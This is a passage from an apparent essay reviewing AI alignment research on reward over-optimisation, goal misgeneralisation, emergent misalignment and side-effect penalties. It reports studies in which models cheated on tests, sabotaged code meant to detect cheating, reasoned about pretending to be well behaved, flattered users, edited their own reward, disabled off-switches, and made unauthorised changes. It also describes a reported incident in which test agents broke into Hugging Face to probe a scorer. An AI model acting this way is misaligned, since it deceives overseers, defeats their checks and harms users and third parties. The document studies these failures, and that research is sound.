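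Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.1. The true reward, d(1 − 0.1d), then peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Between 5 and 10, further optimisation lowers the true reward, but the model is still better than the original. Beyond 10 it is worse than the original, which is where Marklund and colleagues would begin to call the result harmful. If β were 0.05, the peak would double to 5 and occur at d = 10.

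β fell smoothly as proxy models gained parameters. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward available at a given KL distance, and worked much like stopping early.

Comparing language models of different sizes tests more directly whether capability widens the gap. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable agent automatically exploits a proxy more. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

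Normal regressional error never makes the true reward fall, so it could not have produced these curves. Gao and colleagues attribute them mainly to extremal error. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial error, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy. The experiment also leaves out error from faults in people's choices, because a gold model trained on those choices shares their faults.

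### What later work changes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same rise and fall across different training methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. The reinforcement learning formula suggests why. If developers cover a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each, the final reward is βd log k higher than with a single stage, so going from one stage to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which nobody has established.

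The survey also claims that too much training against a flawed score will eventually lower real quality. This is too strong as a general rule, because it never happens when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

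largest gain ≈ σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. More optimisation helps while K is below log(pM). Above that, the data are not enough to determine which of the remaining answers are better, so K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the amount of data.

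The ceiling itself rises very slowly. If p were 1, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, even when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. This is good evidence that the peak grows far more slowly than M or √M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the labels were noisy. They did not use human judges or train a model against the proxies, so the formula remains untested where developers would most want to use it.

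Their proof also helps explain when a proxy turns harmful. It assumes that each answer's proxy reward is its average true reward given the data. Expected proxy reward and expected true reward are then equal for any policy that relies on the same data, so optimising the proxy harder makes the gains level off but cannot reduce expected true reward. *Embedded Agency* suggests this remedy for the coach, and the proof assumes it is carried out perfectly. The falling curves of 2022 therefore suggest that real reward models are overconfident about answers unlike those in their training data. Lowering the scores of such answers enough would make true reward level off instead of falling, but doing that correctly requires knowing how rewards vary among unfamiliar answers.

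A proxy can also be bad from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through training. Between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model avoided answering.

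By step 45 the legal model's KL divergence was still below 0.01, so only an extremely tight limit on divergence would have caught the decline. But the correlation between proxy and true reward was close to zero throughout training. *Correlated Proxies* argues that a bad result is arguably not reward hacking if the score was never a good proxy. On that view, the legal model is evidence about choosing measures carelessly, not about what happens when a good measure is strongly optimised.

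### Eleven hours or 270

Tests, like training scores, can stop measuring what they were designed to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

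The test is meant to measure what work a model can do, but its result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. This is close to the adversarial case that Gao and colleagues thought was out of reach in 2022. It doesn't show that cheating grows with capability, because it concerns a single model. To show that, METR would have to apply the same two counting rules to a series of increasingly capable models on the same tasks, and find that the gap between the two results grows.

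### What would settle it

The 2022 comparison of two language models was the right kind of experiment, but it covered too narrow a range of capability. Researchers could repeat it by optimising a long series of increasingly capable systems against the same reward model. At each stage, they would need to check true quality without relying on another learned judge, for example by running code on hidden test cases or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. The results would show that capability itself widens the gap if, in more capable systems, true quality peaked after less optimisation or fell more steeply after the peak.

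Developers usually improve their reward models along with their systems, so a second series should improve both. Larger reward models reduced the damage in 2022. If reward models improve as fast as the systems they score, the peak could keep rising even if a fixed reward model would fail sooner and sooner.

A smooth curve would still offer only limited reassurance, because Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then collapsed suddenly. Small tests before the collapse would have shown no problem. The evidence for light-tailed errors is also limited, because it comes from what one chat model and one search algorithm happened to find. A system that can alter the program computing its score could produce errors as large as that program allows, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement on the answers that the most capable systems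 find.

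## What goals trained models acquire

Gao and colleagues' curves show how a model's answers get worse when training pushes it too hard towards a flawed score, but not what goals the model acquires. A model that cheats on a test may have acquired the goal of getting high scores wherever it can. It may have a habit of cheating only in situations like those in its training. Or it may be imitating a kind of person from its training text who cheats, and who also lies and gives cruel advice.

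These possibilities imply different behavior. A model with a stable goal should keep pursuing it in new settings and find new methods for achieving it. A habit tied to a context should disappear outside that context. A model that imitates a character should also show traits of that character that nobody trained.

### Creatures that fell over and organisms that played dead

Some of the older evidence comes from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs with small random changes, scores the copies and uses the best ones as parents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of unexpected results.

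In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, scoring them by their average speed over a ten-second life. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. Both scores left out something the researchers wanted, so these cases fit the view that incomplete objectives cause the harm. They are not evidence about learned goals, because a creature can score well by falling over without having a goal.

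In another experiment, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The scoring was correct, but the environment was flawed because the researchers happened to present food and poison strictly in turn. Some high-scoring networks ignored most of what they could sense and alternated between eating and not eating, which worked only in that sequence.

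Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble ordinary ones. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms began to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it could then benefit from the task outside.

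These organisms didn't need to represent a test or want to evade it. Ofria deleted the organisms he measured replicating fast, so the fast replicators that remained were those his measurements missed. He eventually solved the problem by comparing each organism's replication rate in its normal environment with its ancestors' rates. Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

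### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent crosses a level from left to right, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The reward matched what the researchers wanted, so a faulty objective did not cause this behaviour.

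Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. An observer compares two probabilities for the path that an agent takes:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R), summed over possible rewards R

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) · P(d), summed over fixed rules of movement d

If an agent earns little reward but is more likely than not to be goal-directed, it is competently pursuing a different goal. In a small grid, an agent that walked to the goal's former location had a 99.99 percent chance of being goal-directed by this test, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had about a 7 percent chance. The calculation soon becomes too large in complicated environments, so the researchers relied on further experiments for CoinRun.

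The agents could have been pursuing either the wall or the right-hand direction. When researchers made the wall permeable, the agents that reached it went through in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. One training run had therefore produced two proxies in the same system, with the agent's actions directed at moving right and its reward estimates tied to the wall.

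Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins everywhere. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agents, which learned to fetch cheese from the top right corner of a maze, kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Variety helps only if it separates the proxy from the real objective. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) trained its standard agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right end, and that agent still learned the wrong goal. The paper reports that another agent pursued the coin correctly after it continued learning on the new levels without reward information from them.

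Of these experiments, CoinRun comes closest to showing a stable wrong goal, since the agents moved right in level after level. But the goal is very simple, and Langosco and colleagues note that their work does not demonstrate a network that searches for plans internally. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a correct objective does not guarantee a matching goal. It also supports their critics, because people who knew which proxy the agent had learned could correct it by changing a few levels.

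### From bad code to bad advice

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, rising to 65 percent when the wording resembled a coding task.

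In the control experiments, models trained on secure replies to the same requests stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the same insecure replies when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Broad changes in a model's behavior seemed to depend on what the code implied about someone who would write it unasked, since flawed code alone did not cause them.

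Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not produce the effect. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training does not fully explain it. Reinforcement learning produced it too. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than 6,000 written replies, Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had something like a general "bad" setting that training could easily reach.

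They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened them, then tested the top 1,000 by turning each one up. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned ones. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

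In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

This is good evidence for an imitated character. A habit of writing bad code would not explain the praise for Nazis, and if the model had a stable goal of harming users, a stated teaching purpose would not have made such a difference. The results partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, because good scores on a narrow task hid a broad change that nobody had asked for. But the character is a familiar villain from human writing, which fits Collier's complaint that AI motives so far have not been especially alien.

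It is less certain how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the data, with only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models in the same way on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 questions. Matched models trained on good replies showed almost no effect, which suggests that the questions themselves were not causing it. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, so narrow fine-tuning may produce several misaligned characters rather than one. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

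### Cheating with and without permission

Betley's dataset was artificial. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a setup closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it also began to reason about pretending to be well behaved and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

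OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the test consists of 44 conversational questions. At Anthropic, too, ordinary safety training removed the misbehaviour from conversations, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

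MacDiarmid and colleagues then made one change to the training, telling the model that cheating was allowed. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Since cheating earned the same reward in both cases, the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned. On Turner's account of reinforcement, training without permission may strengthen a disposition to break rules, because that disposition led to the cheating. With permission, the model can cheat by following instructions, so training may not strengthen that disposition.

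Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove misalignment or only hide it. They asked fine-tuned models ordinary questions and then similar questions that contained a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as computer code. One dataset consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes were poisonous.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
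|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest harmless | 0% | 8.7% for a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, the rest good conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the trained models rarely or never said they were Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also make them say they were Hitler.

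These models combine a habit with a character, because a narrow cue brings out the same broad misbehaviour that Betley found. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that training often produces this kind of patchwork. The remedies still lowered the rates, in one case to about one answer in 240 with the cue present. Two features of Anthropic's training may also have made inoculation work better there. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own replies instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. Adding written reasoning to the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, though neither change eliminated the problem.

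### Flattery and the thumbs-up

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that the company began rolling it back three days later. In early May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the model did well on the standard tests and a trial suggested that users liked it. None of the tests before release measured flattery specifically.

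The online shop had the same problem with star ratings. The model became more flattering when OpenAI changed the reward in a way that favoured flattery. This is evidence that the objective was flawed, but not that the model had acquired a goal that differed from it. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated these replies as better. A developer who trains on such ratings will get more flattery unless another part of the objective discourages it.

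*If Anyone Builds It* describes flattery both as a squirrel-like drive and as learning to do "whatever makes the humans press thumbs-up". Only the drive would persist with a user who gave flattery a thumbs-down, as the shop assistant's flattery did with trade buyers. Measuring how often models flatter cannot distinguish the two, because most users like flattery. For now the evidence favours a habit that ratings reinforced and that can be weakened. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, on questions designed to provoke flattery, flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5.

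Limited evidence also suggests that learning to flatter users can lead a model to worse behavior. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, the first of which rewarded it for flattering a user's political views. In a final setting, where the model could edit its own reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The behavior was rare even though the researchers had chosen the tasks to encourage it.

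### A break-in during a test

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability without their usual guardrails broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR published an independent investigation on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

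That finding matters for Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its target. An agent that does not care how its work is scored has little reason to investigate the scorer. Developers now train models on enormous numbers of automatically scored tasks, and this training may reward attention to the scorer. The agents also found new methods and kept going past barriers, so their behavior looks more like the pursuit of a goal than anything in CoinRun does.

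But the agents were in a hacking test, so breaking into systems was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. The incident cannot show whether the same models would give any attention to a scorer while answering a shop's customers. It also doesn't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents were reading one another's messages and some may have followed the others. The most cautious reading is that the goal was stable within the test and may or may not extend beyond it.

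The harm to Hugging Face fits the view that an agent pursuing an incomplete objective will damage what the objective leaves out. It also illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about new options, because OpenAI had not planned for the agents to work together or to leave the test.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Training on a narrow set of examples can also improve behaviour that the examples do not cover. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using data that were almost entirely in English. The resulting model, InstructGPT, also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. Nobody had rewarded it for following instructions in French, for example, but a general habit of following instructions was apparently easier to learn than one limited to English. People found this effect useful even though the training did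 not value it, and it supports the critics who argue that training tends to connect what a model knows to what it does.

Emergent misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Training on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5 percent. A little good training data seems to restore the model's usual assistant persona.

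*An Emergent Mirage* also found almost immediate recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in reply length between its good and bad datasets. Whether length also affected OpenAI's result is unknown. After removing that difference, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. A character that is so easy to replace is not a deeply held goal. This is reassuring about the villain, but it also means that further training could easily replace the helpful assistant.

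Changes to the original training text may last longer. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding made-up documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened these differences without removing them. Along with Vetter's villains, this suggests that models draw their characters partly from stories that developers can change.

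In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is the strongest recent support for the view that developers, unlike natural selection, can find and correct what goes wrong. But it is a company's report on its own work, and the researchers could only target failures that somebody had already noticed. Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models would also have counted as repaired until somebody asked them about fishing. The ten fixes would be much stronger evidence if they held up against cues chosen by people who had not seen how the automated researchers worked.

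### Forecasts that could decide the matter

Researchers proposed most of these explanations of emergent misalignment after seeing the results. Once a model has given bad medical advice, it is easy to say that it has adopted a villain's persona, but an explanation that also fits the opposite result explains little. Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations make competing predictions, and that nobody has been able to test them against one another because each rests on different models, data and training. A shared set of models and questions makes such tests possible.

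In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From this they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the result depends on what the model already contains, as the character account implies. Wang and colleagues found an early sign of misalignment that appears after training. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

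An experiment could decide between these accounts if supporters of each wrote down probabilities before training started. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code in three versions: with no explanation, with the user's permission, and with an irrelevant cue, such as a mention of fish, in every request. The character account predicts broad misbehaviour in the first version and much less in the second, in a pattern that matches a particular villain. If the model learns a habit tied to context, the third version should misbehave mainly on questions about fish. If it acquires a stable goal of producing insecure systems, it should also pursue that goal in other ways, such as approving flawed code that someone else wrote, whether or not the cue is present.

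The results would then favour each account in proportion to their probability under it. If a result had an 80 percent chance under one account and a 20 percent chance under another, it would favour the first by four to one. Five independent results like that would favour it by 1,024 to one. Results from five fine-tunings of the same model would count for much less, because they share the same starting point.

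The wider dispute about evolution also needs forecasts. The critics should expect failures outside training to become rarer as models grow and their training becomes more varied. Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour to break down when a more capable model finds new options, but they also say that nobody can predict what form this will take, which makes their prediction almost impossible to refute. They could still forecast how often a model will take a harmful option from a set that outsiders devise and keep secret until its training is over. The model must also be unable to tell that it is being tested, or the result may be no more reliable than Ofria's measurements of organisms that had stopped replicating.

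## Whether an agent can be made to limit its side effects

Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over to save a few steps. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used this example to ask how a designer could protect things that nobody thought to list.

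The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and every new room contains new things to break. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding unnamed attributes constant therefore needs a way to measure change without listing those attributes. Amodei and colleagues thought a general measure might work because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better.

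### Putting a price on lost options

The crudest general penalty charges the robot for every difference from the room's starting state. This treats a chair that somebody can push back like a vase that nobody can mend. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging for lost options instead. At each step the agent receives

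r − β · d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. This is a charge and not a ban, so an agent that someone has asked for an omelette can still break eggs if the reward is large enough.

For relative reachability, d is the average, over all possible states s, of

max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, and a box that can stand in any of ten places has 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 states. Breaking one vase makes half of them permanently unreachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking both raises d to 0.75. Moving the box doesn't change d, because the agent can move it back.

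An older measure was based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for one broken vase, so a robot that had broken one had no reason to avoid breaking more. Relative reachability improves on this by penalizing each further breakage, but in a room with many vases each penalty is half the one before, and the tenth is less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but this requires someone to know which states those are.

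Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent never pursues them, but it estimates how well it could. Q_i(s, a) is the most it could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

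R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose the robot with the box has three auxiliary goals: having a whole vase, having fragments on the floor and being near the door. Going around the vase takes longer, so the robot earns a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable: vase, fragments, door | Total change | Score at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5, 4, 11 | 0 | 0 |
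| Go through the vase | 1 | 0, 7, 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Go around | 0.9 | 5, 4, 10 | 1 | 0.87 |

The robot goes around the vase. If λ were below about 0.29, it would break the vase, and if λ were above 18, it would stay where it was.

Random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, probably including the one the designer intended. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five random goals were enough.

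The formula counts gains as well as losses, as with the fragments. This matters when people are about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch would make the agent better able to achieve almost anything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty at all.

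Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a tiny simulated restaurant, where a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish doesn't help. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is best, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.8.

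Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A hospital system that worked this way would have a reason to cure a patient and then let the illness return.

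Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves both problems. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it happens, and none for leaving the sushi alone. But the agent has to simulate later steps, because a vase placed on a belt doesn't break immediately.

Doing nothing can be harmful, however. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that a driver using this baseline might conclude that the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because doing nothing on a winding road would always end in a crash. Following the road would be a better default, but it is specific to the task, and the aim was to avoid task-by-task specification.

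Both measures did well in all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests when they used the better baseline. The third test was a box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which the shortest path leaves a box stuck in a corner. Turner and colleagues' full method passed five tests of their own. An ordinary agent failed three of them by wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off-switch. Relative reachability failed two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than whether the penalty concerned states or goals.

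All of this assumes that the agent can foresee its effects on the world. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. A robot cannot penalise itself for spreading a mess that it does not recognise.

### Green cells

SafeLife is a harder test. Wainwright and Eckersley built it on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in some places or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. A separate score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have ended up without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley's own agents learned the tasks but caused large side effects.

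In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation with only one auxiliary goal. A small network derived this goal from random exploration. They compared the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
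| Build patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These results were encouraging in 2020, because the grids had billions of possible states and nobody had told the agent about green cells. But the researchers tested most of the agents on the same eight levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When the penalty for side effects was heavy enough, the agent stopped moving.

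The crude penalty on any difference from the starting state limited side effects as well or better in the three tasks where only the agent changed anything. In the fourth, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

### The wetland goes too

A beaver with a strong penalty of this kind would not build a dam, because the pond would change what nearly every other animal in the valley can do. The penalty does not distinguish a new wetland from a washed-out railway. A pollution charge, by contrast, applies only to a harm that somebody has identified. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all differences can hinder desirable change. Counting only losses would discourage improvements less, but the penalty would no longer protect the off-switch.

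How much an agent loses by limiting its side effects depends on its job. A robot that carries boxes loses little by leaving everything else alone, but a system meant to find new medicines is useful only if it changes a great deal, and many of the best changes may be ones nobody requested.

These penalties give some weight to side effects that the agent's goal leaves out. But they act through the stated objective, so they can fail because of goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained around green cells may learn to preserve only green cells.

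### What language-model agents do unasked

Agents that work with email and files today mostly take instructions in words. They are trained on a great deal of text about what people object to, so they might have less need for a general penalty on side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often they exceed their instructions. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. Eleven models tried each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

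The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous, for example when a user asked the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan and there were two such emails. Every model had been instructed to ask the user in such cases. On clear requests the rate was 8.4 percent, which includes runs where the agent changed the wrong thing and so failed the task. Side effects in the narrower sense, where the agent did what the user wanted but also made an unauthorised change, occurred in 4.1 percent of successful runs on clear requests.

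Agents that complete tasks about equally often can differ in how often they make such errors. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. Breaking a task's rules does not necessarily cause harm, and the study did not measure how serious the consequences would have been.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked directly for harm in coding tasks. They had AI models slightly reword ordinary requests until an agent completed the task but also did some specific damage. In one case, a user wanted a script that merges two files and can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent prevented duplicates by emptying the second file.

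Chen and colleagues kept the best 150 of 1,046 such tasks and gave them to four stronger models. On average the models completed 95.1 percent of the tasks, and in 58.2 percent of all cases they both completed the task and did the damage. That is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks on which an agent had already caused harm. Human reviewers also judged four of a sample of 25 tasks invalid. The study is more informative in showing that tasks on which weaker models caused harm also led stronger models to cause it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 27 percent of the tasks safely and GPT-5.6 Sol 45 percent, so the problem persists in the newest models.

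The older penalties probably would not fix this. Forwarding an email is irreversible whether or not it is the right one, so a measure of lost options would not separate the mistake from the intended action. A reachability penalty for emptying the file might be very small, because the text survives in the merged file and could be restored, but the user may not find out that the file is empty until they need it.

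Overman and Bayati (2026) nevertheless adapt the idea in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as weaker models, and raise or lower λ according to how often violations occur. Other safeguards apply to single actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a safeguard that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also describes a widely used protocol that lets a tool's provider label the tool as destructive, though the label is only advisory.

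### Learning from how people left the room

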